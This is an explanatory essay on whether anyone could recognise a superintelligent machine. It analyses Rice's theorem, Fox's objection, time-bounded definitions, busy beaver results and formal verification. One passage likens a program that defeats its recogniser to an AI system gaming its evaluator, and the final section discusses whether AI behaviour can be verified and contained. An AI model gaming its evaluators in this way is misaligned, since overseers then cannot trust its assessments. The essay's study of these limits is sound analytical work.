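# Can we know when superintelligence arrives, or whether a machine is more intelligent than humans?

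## The claim and the two questions it raises

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that would far surpass every human in practically every intellectual domain. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about it since the 1960s, usually to ask whether anyone could build it and what would follow if someone did. A separate question is whether people could tell that they had built it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) wrote that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They argued that no computer program can solve the problem of deciding whether a machine exhibits intelligence.

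The sentence comes near the end of their paper, in a short section called "Deciding Intelligence". It rests on one appeal to Rice's theorem (1953). Under this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves that way. Alfonseca and colleagues give "display superintelligence" as an example of such behaviour. They then list four textbook problems that the theorem makes unsolvable, such as whether two machines halt on exactly the same inputs, before turning to software verification. They never show that the theorem covers superintelligence, which is a noticeable gap because they formally state and prove their main result, on containing a superintelligent machine.

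The claim is also older than the journal article. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made it in almost the same words in their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, at the end of a discussion of a different problem. For the journal, they gave the claim its own heading but added nothing to the argument.

Most people will have met this claim in a stronger form, through the Max Planck Society's press release for the article, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. It says the researchers "demonstrate" that we may not know when such machines have arrived. It also replaces the researchers' phrase "exhibits intelligence" with "intelligence superior to humans", which adds a comparison with people. Critics soon objected to the use of Rice's theorem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk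 (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs and doesn't rule out deciding the question for particular ones. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes that the theorem settles the matter even for arbitrary programs.

### What "undecidable" means

The claim depends on a technical term, which in turn depends on a model of computing that Alan Turing published in 1936. This account draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or none, and a head that scans one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. Its program is a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right,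 and which state to enter next. For example, a machine with two states can print 0101 and so on forever. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and enters the second; in the second it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first. Other machines stop when they reach a special halting state, and their output is the symbols then on the tape.

This crude device matters because nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that it cannot do. Most computer scientists accept that none exists, an assumption known as the Church–Turing thesis. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other machine from its own tape and does what that machine would do. Since the model allows unlimited tape and time, a task that no Turing machine can do would also be impossible for any computer that anyone could build. But a Turing machine can do some calculations that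 no real computer could, because they need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every member of a set of inputs, such as "is this number prime?" asked about every whole number. The problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every input, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Both terms describe the problem as a whole, not the question for a single input.

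Turing's work led to the best-known undecidable problem, the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. A short argument shows that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose one could, and call it H. For any program and input, H correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". We can use H to write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and runs H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever".

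When D runs on its own text, it either stops or runs forever. If it stops, H must have returned "runs forever". If it runs forever, H must have returned "halts". H's answer is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Despite this result, we can still see that the two-state machine above never stops. As Alfonseca and colleagues note in their list of terms, the result rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out predicting what many programs will do. Mathematicians also use the result to prove that other problems are undecidable, usually by showing that an algorithm for solving the new problem would also solve the halting problem.

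Running a program and watching it solves half of the halting problem. If the program stops, the answer is yes. If it never stops, the observer waits forever, and waiting never reveals that the answer is no. Computer scientists call such a problem semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every true "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The opposite problem, whether a program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. If an algorithm could confirm every case in which a program never stops, one could run it alongside the program and see which finished first. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

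### What a machine would have to surpass

Alfonseca and colleagues use the claim's other term, "superintelligent", in two ways. In their introduction, they borrow a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a superintelligence as smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field. In their list of terms, however, a superintelligent machine is a programmable machine that takes the state of the world as its input, acts on the world through its output, and can simulate a universal Turing machine. This definition includes no comparison with people, and an ordinary office computer with a few sensors and enough memory would satisfy it. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so humans already have the ability they require, and it cannot be what separates a superhuman mind from a human one.

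The usual starting point for a definition that compares machines with people is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. It defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good counted designing machines among those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

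Bostrom's definitions are close to this but somewhat looser. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The 1998 definition uses the individual brain as its standard. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they do things that no single person can, because they are not intellects and do badly in many fields, such as real-time conversation. A machine might therefore be much better at science than any individual scientist and still produce less science than all scientists together.

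All of these definitions share two requirements, which are hard to meet for different reasons. The first is breadth. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still not a superintelligence, a point Bostrom's book makes with the program Deep Fritz. To establish breadth, someone has to list the domains and judge the machine on each. Under Good's wording, a machine fails if even one gifted person can keep up with it in a single activity. Bostrom's "practically" and "virtually" allow exceptions, but he does not say how many, or whether failing at social skills would count for more than failing at crosswords.

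The other requirement is a margin, since being slightly better than the best human is not enough. Some domains allow no such margin. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no intellect could far surpass a sensible ten-year-old at it. Where a margin is possible, "far" may refer to quite different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The guide compares these to the ways a baker can be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

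Some of these forms are easier to measure than others. "Ten times as fast" has a clear meaning, but the guide concedes that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intellect by a given factor. Suppose a machine takes a minute to find a proof that would have taken a good mathematician a year. The machine is far ahead in speed but level with the mathematician in the quality of the result. Someone would still have to decide how great a lead counts as "far", since none of the definitions gives a figure.

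### Two questions, and four ways to answer them

The 2021 sentence mixes two questions. The first is whether a given machine is more intelligent than humans, a comparison that doesn't in itself involve dates. This standard is easier to meet than superintelligence, since a machine could be more intelligent than people by some reasonable measure without being far ahead of them or ahead in almost everything.

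The second question is when a superintelligent machine will exist. People who ask it may want recognition, which is knowing that superintelligence has arrived, or prediction, which is knowing beforehand when it will. Recognition depends on the first question, because someone has to examine existing machines and find that one of them qualifies. Prediction concerns machines that nobody has built yet, so it relies on a different kind of evidence. For example, Bostrom argued in the 1990s that superhuman machines would come within the first third of the twenty-first century. He based his argument on the processing power of the brain and the growth of computer speed, so he didn't need a program to inspect, and none existed.

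We could be able to forecast an event without being able to recognize it when it happens, or the reverse. A demographer may forecast fairly well the year the world's population will pass nine billion, but nobody will be able to identify the birth that takes it past that number. A superintelligence, on the other hand, might surprise every forecaster when it arrives and still be obvious to everyone within a week.

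The argument from Rice's theorem concerns only recognition. The algorithm it rules out would take a program's text as input and return a verdict on that program, without considering time. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it doesn't affect how predictable the date of arrival is. The word "when" in "know when superintelligent machines have arrived" makes this easy to overlook.

Saying that something cannot be determined "in principle" is also ambiguous. The phrase has at least four senses here, and a question may be answerable in one sense but not another.

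Alfonseca and colleagues use the first sense, in which an algorithm exists that always stops with the right answer. Such an algorithm can exist even for questions whose answers most people cannot check. Chess has a finite number of positions, so an algorithm could in theory find the best move in every one of them, but a beginner who saw that move could not confirm that it was the best.

In the second sense, determining which of two things is greater means placing both on a common scale. This can fail even when each separate fact is easy to establish. Anyone with a stopwatch can verify that a sprinter wins over 100 metres and a marathon runner over 42 kilometres, but neither is the better runner overall until someone decides how much each distance counts.

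A third sense is that a weaker judge can verify an answer, even one it could never have found. People who could not factorise a very large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. Verification is sometimes possible even when no general algorithm can solve the problem. The halting problem is undecidable, but if a stronger mind reports that a certain program halts after a million steps, a much weaker one can check by running the program for a million steps.

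The fourth sense is prediction. A quantity can be measurable without being predictable. For example, seismologists can measure the size of an earthquake soon after it strikes, but they cannot predict the day of the next one.

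## Whether a program could recognise superintelligence in any machine

Alfonseca and colleagues cited Rice's theorem to rule out a program that could correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is superintelligent. They didn't include the theorem's proof, which is short and shows what must be true of superintelligence for the theorem to apply.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

Every program computes a function, which maps each input to the program's output and has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. Different programs can compute the same function, just as adding a column of figures from the top or from the bottom gives the same total. A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on the function the program computes. According to Rice's theorem, every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

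*Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) points out that some properties of programs must be undecidable, because there are more properties than algorithms to decide them. Rice's theorem rules out recognisers for even very simple properties. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it correctly adds one to any whole number. Testing can't confirm that a program is correct, because there is always another number to try, and a program that is right a billion times may be wrong the next time.

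To apply the theorem to superintelligence, assume that superintelligence is behavioural and that at least one program, A, has it. Suppose also that someone has written a recogniser, R, whose verdict is always right. Now take any program T and any input x. From these we can write a new program, N, which does two things when it receives an input y:

1. It runs T on x, leaving y aside.
2. If T halts, N discards T's output and runs A on y.

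If T halts on x, N reaches the second step for every input y and outputs exactly what A would. It computes the same function as A, so it is superintelligent. If T runs forever on x, N never gets past the first step and never outputs anything, so it is not superintelligent. R's output for N would therefore show whether T halts on x. The same method would work for every T and x, so R would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so R cannot exist.

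*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives this proof for behavioural properties in general. Some of these properties, such as "never prints a swear word", hold for programs that never output anything. For such a property, the proof starts from a program that lacks it, and R's two verdicts swap meanings.

R only reads the text of N, so nobody has to run N, which may take forever. That text can be written by joining the texts of T and A with a few extra lines. Nobody needs to have a superintelligent program either. If one exists, so does this method of solving the halting problem, even if nobody could write it down today, and the method's existence is enough for the contradiction.

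The proof shows that R must fail on some program but doesn't identify one, whereas another version does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies programs that judge whether a proposed agent is strictly better than an existing one. For any such program, it constructs a candidate that the program misjudges. For superintelligence, the candidate would be a program that obtains a copy of its own text, runs R on it, and does the opposite of what R predicts: it stays silent forever if R outputs "yes" and acts as A if R outputs "no". (Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that programs can obtain their own text.) *The Self-Improvement Problem* likens this to an AI system that games its evaluator. It also proves that a seemingly easier task is impossible, because no search program can always find an improvement on the existing agent in a computer-generated stream of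 candidates, even when the stream contains one.

That work also applies to comparisons between minds. "Better than this particular agent" is a behavioural property once someone has fixed the agent and the meaning of "better", so it is undecidable too. The problem remains even though today's AI systems are neural networks rather than tape machines. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends Rice's theorem to an idealised form of recurrent network, a type that carries an internal state from one step to the next.

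A recogniser might still be useful if it could settle only one of the two answers, but the program N shows that no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program is not superintelligent. Such an algorithm would also confirm every case in which T runs forever, which no algorithm can do. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* explains that, under a stronger form of Rice's theorem, every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is at least as hard as either the halting problem or its opposite. For any such property, there is at least one answer, "yes" or "no", that no algorithm can confirm in every case where it is true.

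### What the 2021 argument assumes

Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any "non-trivial" property of a Turing machine, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. They leave out the word "behavioural", and without it the statement is false. Fox gives the counterexample of having a certain number of states. Some machines have exactly twelve states and others don't, yet anyone can find out which by counting the states in the rule table. The omission doesn't affect the four textbook problems in the 2021 article, since all four are about behaviour. It does matter for superintelligence, because it hides the assumption that superintelligence is a behavioural property, which needs an argument.

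With the missing word restored, the claim rests on three premises. The first two are about superintelligence itself: it is behavioural, and some programs have it while others lack it. The third is that the question covers all programs, but someone who cares about only one particular machine does not need a method that covers them all.

Many programs are not superintelligent, including every program that never outputs anything, but it is less certain whether any program is. If none is, a program that always outputs "no" would correctly judge every machine. The argument that we may be unable to recognise superintelligent machines therefore depends on such machines being possible.

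Fox defends this in two steps. The first extends the Church–Turing thesis to all physical processes, so that if a superintelligent machine is possible, some Turing machine program describes how it acts. The second considers whether machines could get stuck at about the human level, which might happen if, for every field in which machines beat people, there were another in which people beat machines. Fox finds the idea of such a limit harder to defend as machines overtake people in more fields, and suspects that it comes from picturing intelligence as a scale with a mouse at one end and Einstein at the other. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Fox thinks that a village idiot and Einstein would be almost indistinguishable on a scale of all possible minds.

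These arguments make the premise plausible but don't prove it, and the wording of the definition matters more than Fox allows. Fox requires a large lead over every human in every intellectual domain. Noughts and crosses alone could then disqualify every machine, because people can already play it perfectly, and a recogniser that always outputs "no" would be correct. Bostrom's definition avoids this absurd result by requiring a lead in only "practically every" domain.

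### Fox's objection

Fox rejects the premise that superintelligence is behavioural, and first distinguishes functions from the machines that compute them. Rice's theorem, as mathematicians usually state it, is about properties of functions. But people who ask whether a machine is intelligent are asking about what Fox calls a trait, which is any set of machines, such as the set of machines with twelve states.

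Fox calls a trait semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every other machine that computes the same function has it too. Semantic traits are the same as behavioural ones, and they correspond to properties of functions. All other traits are syntactic. Having twelve states is syntactic, because anyone can add a useless thirteenth state to a machine without changing its outputs. Rice's theorem carries over only to semantic traits.

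A syntactic trait may still be undecidable, and Rice's theorem does not show which ones are. One example is the trait of having an even number of states and halting on every input. It is syntactic because adding an unused state removes it without changing the machine's behaviour. An algorithm that decided this trait could also be used to decide whether any given machine halts on every input, by first adding an unused state if the machine has an odd number of states. No algorithm can decide this for all machines, so the trait is undecidable.

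Fox argues that intelligence is syntactic because it requires speed. Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT in a form that took a year to answer each query. Fox thinks the delay would affect how intelligent people judged it to be, however good the answers were. A machine that needed an astronomically long time to add two numbers would be an even clearer case. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so if speed matters, intelligence depends on more than which function a program computes.

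Fox calls a trait time-bounded if there is a single computable limit, t(n), such that every machine with the trait halts within t(n) steps on every input of length n. Proposition 9 implies that every time-bounded trait that at least one machine has is syntactic. Any program can be slowed down by any amount without changing its outputs, for example by making it count to a million or a billion before it answers. So for any machine with the trait, there is a program that computes the same function but exceeds the limit, and therefore lacks the trait. The trait is syntactic because it includes one program for the function and excludes another.

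Fox conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded (Conjecture 1) and that superintelligence is too (Conjecture 3). Fox is more confident of Conjecture 3, because a superintelligence has to outperform people at everything, including activities that reward speed, such as bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two for the whole game. If superintelligence is time-bounded, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and Fox concludes that it "may well be decidable" as far as anyone knows.

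Speed matters, because a program that needed billions of years to produce its first reply could not outperform anyone at anything. The objection therefore succeeds against the 2021 argument as published. But it defeats only one proof of undecidability, and it gives no reason to think that a recogniser exists.

Fox does offer another possible way to prove that intelligence is undecidable. Under this theorem, a syntactic trait is undecidable if it includes all the programs for at least one function and only a finite number of programs outside such complete families. However, a time-bounded trait can never include all the programs for a function, since some of them will always be too slow. If Fox's conjectures are right, the theorem cannot apply to intelligence or superintelligence, and a proof would need a different method.

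### When only the growth of running time matters

One such proof was already available in *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008), which Fox does not cite. In it, the computer scientist Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to properties that depend on running time as well as behaviour. The extended theorem ignores constant factors in running time, so two programs count as equally fast if, for example, one always takes between half and three times as long as the other, however long the input. Asperti proved (Theorem 14) that a property is undecidable if some programs have it, others lack it, and it never distinguishes between programs that compute the same function equally fast in this sense.

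A property of programs can be undecidable even if it depends on their speed. For example, merge sort sorts a list of n items in a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n, while insertion sort can take a number proportional to n², which is far more for long lists. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, show that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it sorts correctly in time proportional to n log n.

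The reason is that when T halts on x, the program N from the proof of Rice's theorem is as fast as A up to a constant factor. N first runs T on x, which takes a fixed number of steps, c, whatever y is. It then runs A on y. If A takes a(y) steps, N takes c + a(y). Since A takes at least one step on any input, this total is between a(y) and (c + 1) × a(y). (On a machine with one tape, N also has to work on blank squares beside y and wipe them afterwards, but that adds only another fixed number of steps.) If c is a million and A takes a billion steps to answer a hard question, N takes 0.1% longer than A. When T doesn't halt on x, N never answers. A recogniser for fast superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, just as before.

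This applies to some definitions that include speed. For example, one might call a program superintelligent only if its answers are far better than any human's and its running time grows no faster than the square of the question's length. Multiplying the running time by a constant doesn't change whether a program meets this standard. So if any program meets it, the standard is undecidable.

Asperti's theorem does not cover Fox's conjectures, though, because it applies only to traits that are unaffected by constant factors in running time. A time-bounded trait has one limit for all its members. If constant factors made no difference to membership, the trait would also include versions of each member that were ten times slower, a thousand times slower and so on, and no single limit could hold for all of them. In the example of the slow ChatGPT, a reply takes a year instead of ten seconds, which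 makes the program about three million times slower. That is a constant factor, so by Asperti's standard the two versions are equally fast.

One reason to ignore constant factors when judging a program is that its speed depends on the computer that runs it, and a new chip can make every reply faster without anyone changing the program. But people deal with machines rather than abstract programs, and a machine that takes a year to reply is not much of a rival to them. Judging by that standard requires a fixed time limit, and neither Rice's theorem nor Asperti's applies to a test with such a limit.

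Later versions of these theorems help with the lack of a precise definition of superintelligence. The theorems sort programs into classes of equivalent programs. For Rice's theorem, programs in the same class compute the same function, and for Asperti's they must also be equally fast. Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Simonsen relaxed the requirement that a property treat all members of a class alike, and Baldan and colleagues built on their work. For ordinary one-tape machines, a set of programs is undecidable if it includes all of one class and none of another.

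The theorem therefore applies even if the definition of superintelligence is vague. People may disagree about borderline cases and settle them however they like. As long as one group contains a clear case of superintelligence and all its equivalents, and the other contains a clear case of its absence and all its equivalents, no algorithm can separate the two.

Baldan and colleagues also consider a cautious checker, which never approves a program that lacks a property but may wrongly reject some that have it. Such a checker is easy to build, for instance by having it reject every program, but if the property is behavioural, it must reject at least one program for every function. A cautious checker for superintelligence would therefore reject, for every superintelligent way of behaving, some program that behaves in exactly that way.

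### When there is a fixed time limit

The construction of N fails under a fixed time limit, because nobody knows in advance how long T will run. If T takes a trillion steps to halt, N will be too slow to count as superintelligent, even though it eventually gives A's answers. A different construction avoids this problem by making N fail late instead of answering late.

The idea comes from work on running time. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked whether an algorithm could check that a given machine always halts within t(n) steps on inputs of length n. For machines with several tapes, Gajser proved that no algorithm can do so if t(n) is at least n + 1 for every n. The proof uses a machine that runs another program for about as many steps as the machine's input has symbols. The machine then halts on time if that program is still running, and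 enters an endless loop if it has already halted. The machine therefore keeps to the limit on every input only if the other program never halts. Gajser credits the inspiration to an answer that Emanuele Viola posted on an internet forum.

The same trick works for superintelligence. Let A be a program that is superintelligent under some definition with a fixed time limit, and take any program T and input x as before. The new version of N does the following with an input y:

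1. It simulates T on x for as many steps as y has symbols.
2. If T has not halted by then, N runs A on y.
3. If T has halted, N fails on purpose, for example by printing a single 0.

If T never halts, N acts as A on every input. If T halts after 5,000 steps, N acts as A on every question shorter than 5,000 symbols and fails on all the others. So if the definition requires good performance on questions of every length, N is superintelligent exactly when T never halts. A program that could recognise superintelligence would again solve the halting problem, so superintelligence is undecidable under such a definition, even if Fox is right that it is time-bounded.

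No algorithm can confirm every case of superintelligence, because it would then also confirm every case in which T runs forever, which is impossible. Confirming that a program is not superintelligent may be easier. If an algorithm can score each answer, it could test the program on one question after another, stopping each run at the time limit. It would eventually find a failure if there is one, but would keep testing forever if there is none.

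One of the construction's two conditions is that the time limit must leave room for the simulation. N has to simulate T and clean up before it runs A, which takes a few extra steps for each symbol of y on a machine with several tapes. Some superintelligent program must therefore finish slightly before the limit. This is a weak requirement, because N can simulate far fewer steps than y has symbols, provided that the number of simulated steps keeps growing as the questions get longer. With a spare tape, N could also run T alongside A, one step of each at a time.

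Some time limits are strict enough to make the problem decidable. Gajser gives the example of a machine that may take only five steps on any input. It can never read past the fifth symbol, so an algorithm can learn everything about it by trying all the short inputs. A more realistic limit would be one hour for every task, whatever its length. A machine of a given speed can read only so much in an hour, so a finite number of trials would cover everything it could do, though there would be far too many for anyone to carry out.

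The other condition, that the definition covers questions of every length, is more doubtful. Good's definition compares machines with people on the intellectual activities of people, and those have a limited length. Someone who read 1,500 characters a minute without sleeping for eighty years would read about 63 billion characters. If a machine gave superb answers to every question up to that length and nonsense to anything longer, nobody could finish reading a question it failed, so it would be odd to deny that it was superintelligent because of those questions. But if only the shorter questions count and there is a fixed time limit, there are finitely many runs to check, so some algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

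The problem becomes decidable only with limits on both time and question length. Without a time limit, the original version of N gives no answer to any question if T never halts, so superintelligence would be undecidable even if it depended on a single short question.

Another possibility is to judge machines by their average performance over a task distribution, which is a set of tasks with a weight on each. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way, with a budget that limits the machine's computing time, memory and other resources. Majumdar rejects worst-case definitions because adding one impossible task would disqualify every machine. Majumdar then argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can certify AGI without errors. As it stands, this argument is open to Fox's objection, because AGI under this definition depends on more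 than behaviour. Two agents may behave identically while only one exceeds the budget.

The late-failing program doesn't repair the argument very well. Long tasks can have only a small share of the total weight, so if T runs for a long time before halting, N's eventual failures hardly affect its average. Suppose an algorithm can compute both the weights and the scores, scores run from 0 to 1, and a program passes if its average reaches 0.9. An examiner could choose a finite set of tasks that carries 99.9% of the weight, run the program on each up to the time limit, and work out the average. The remaining tasks could change the result by at most 0.001. The verdict will be right for every program whose average is not within 0.001 of the pass mark, and the examiner can make that margin as small as they like by including more tasks. The question remains undecidable only at the pass mark itself.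 When A averages exactly 0.9, N passes if T runs forever and falls short, perhaps by a tiny amount, if T ever halts.

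## What undecidability implies for one particular machine

Rice's theorem and its extensions rule out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but nobody needs such an algorithm to find out whether one particular machine is superintelligent. For a single machine, the problem is always trivially decidable, because one program always prints "yes", another always prints "no", and one of them is right. The same is true of any finite collection. A hundred machines allow 2^100 possible lists of verdicts, and some program prints the correct list, even if nobody knows which program that is.

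This doesn't help anyone find the answer. Someone still has to study the machine, and we can infer little about how hard that will be from the undecidability of the general problem. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Fox's example from computer science is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the problem it solves is in the class NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions are quick to check), yet computer scientists know that many particular problems are in it.

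Even the programs used in undecidability proofs include easy cases. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) uses programs that must find a whole-number solution to an equation before doing anything else. No algorithm can determine for every such equation whether a solution exists. But one of the paper's examples, x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0, has the obvious solution x = 1, y = 0, z = 0, so the search in that program will succeed.

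### Settling machines one at a time

Alfonseca and colleagues accept the distinction between deciding a question for all programs and deciding it for one, which they discuss in connection with the busy beaver problem, introduced by Tibor Radó in 1962. In one version, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting two-symbol Turing machine with n states takes when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because an n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps will never stop. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that this doesn't rule out finding any particular value, but the methods have to become more complex without limit as n grows.

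Mathematicians previously knew the values only up to four states, and could not tell whether about forty machines with five states halt. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. The computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this value. The team used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Since no method works for all machines, they wrote a series of specialised ones, and 13 machines still needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

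Six-state machines are much harder. Volunteers keep a list of unsettled machines on BusyBeaverWiki, which had 1,458,704 entries for six states in May 2023 and 608 on 30 October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, attributes much of the recent progress to AI solvers. But some of the remaining machines may remain unsettled for a long time. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, settling one called Antihydra means solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a number. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence has included more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. That looks very unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens.

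### Machines that a set of axioms cannot settle

Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), but they cannot use those axioms to prove how some machines behave. In 2016, Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that the student Adam Yedidia had constructed a Turing machine with 7,918 states whose behaviour on a blank tape cannot be proved from ZF, under reasonable assumptions about consistency. Their paper reduced the number of states to 7,910.

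Later machines use a simpler idea, described in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Such a machine checks all possible proofs in ZF, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1, so it runs forever exactly when ZF is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and therefore cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

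The machines have become much smaller. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in 2016, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, several people reduced the number from 335 to 215, mostly with help from AI models. The latest machines have computer-checked proofs, whereas the first machine depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. According to Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, O'Rear's result also went for years without a careful write-up, until the undergraduate Johannes Riebel supplied one in a bachelor's thesis. The proof for five states uses only techniques that ZF can formalise, so the smallest machine that ZF cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states.

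Such a machine can be part of a program whose superintelligence ZF cannot prove. Suppose A is a superintelligent program, under a definition that requires good answers to questions of every length. Given a question, a new program runs the 215-state machine for as many steps as the question has symbols. If the machine is still running, the new program answers as A would. If the machine has halted, the new program prints a single 0. The new program is superintelligent exactly when ZF is consistent, so ZF cannot prove that it is. This is a much better argument for the 2021 claim than Rice's theorem, because it would concern one explicit program if anyone had A.

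Still, the limit depends on the choice of axioms. Someone who adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" can prove at once that the 215-state machine runs forever, although the enlarged system has an unprovable machine of its own. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on the social network Mastodon that a contributor had used GPT-6 Astra to find a smaller example, a 192-state machine that halts only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, but ZF can because it is a stronger theory.

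The missing proof also wouldn't matter much to people using the program. Anyone can run the 215-state machine for a million steps and see that it hasn't halted, which settles how the new program treats every question of up to a million symbols. Only the claim about infinitely many questions remains unproved. Writing a program of this kind also takes deliberate effort, as CSER says of all programs that are unpredictable in principle. There is no known reason why the behavior of a machine built to answer questions would depend on whether set theory is consistent, although nobody has shown that this couldn't happen by accident.

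### Finite machines and infeasible checks

A Turing machine has an endless tape, but a real computer has a fixed amount of memory. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which can hold 2^8,000,000,000 different patterns. If a computer with that much memory runs without outside input, each pattern determines the next, so once a pattern recurs, the computer repeats itself forever. It must therefore either stop within 2^8,000,000,000 steps or never stop, and an algorithm could in principle find out which by counting the steps. That limit is a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

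A language model with a limited input length also has a finite number of possible inputs. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has 50,000 possible tokens and accepts inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4699. Suppose the model always gives the same reply to the same input, and does so within a fixed time. An examiner could then, in principle, try every input and record every reply, so the model's whole behaviour would be a finite table. Any question that an algorithm can answer by applying a precise criterion to that table would be decidable, including a comparison with a similar table of human answers.

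There are too many inputs for anyone ever to carry out that check. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom were a computer that had tested a trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about one input in 10^4589. They could have tested every input of 23 tokens, the length of a short sentence, but not every input of 24.

A problem is infeasible if an algorithm solves it but needs more time or computing power than anyone has, and undecidable if no algorithm solves it even with unlimited time. This difference matters in practice because a better idea can sometimes replace an infeasible calculation with a short one. For example, the current record holder among six-state busy beavers halts, but according to Blanchard and colleagues it takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of twos, each the exponent of the one below, and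 the tower's height is the value of another such tower containing 65,536 twos. No computer could run the machine to the end, but people proved that it halts by working out what it does.

An actual AI system has finite memory and answers questions of limited length, so the obstacle is the size of the calculation rather than undecidability. We do not yet know how much of that calculation people can avoid by understanding the machine.

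### Programs that people write to be checked

One way to avoid undecidability is to choose a program that is easy to reason about. The undecidability theorems cover every possible program, including those designed to defeat the checker, but builders decide which programs they write. CSER points out that engineers can make code more transparent and easier to verify, and could design an AI system not to execute arbitrary subroutines. Researchers in formal verification, a branch of computer science, prove such programs correct.

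Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered and rejected this approach. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. In their view, a superintelligent machine would run software in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

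Part of this argument fails. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, so they can express every algorithm, including many simple ones, and people regularly prove things about particular programs written in them. CSER answers the rest by comparing the machine to humans, who can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper but mostly choose the ones that help with the problem at hand. A machine could likewise be able to simulate any program but never have a reason to simulate most of them.

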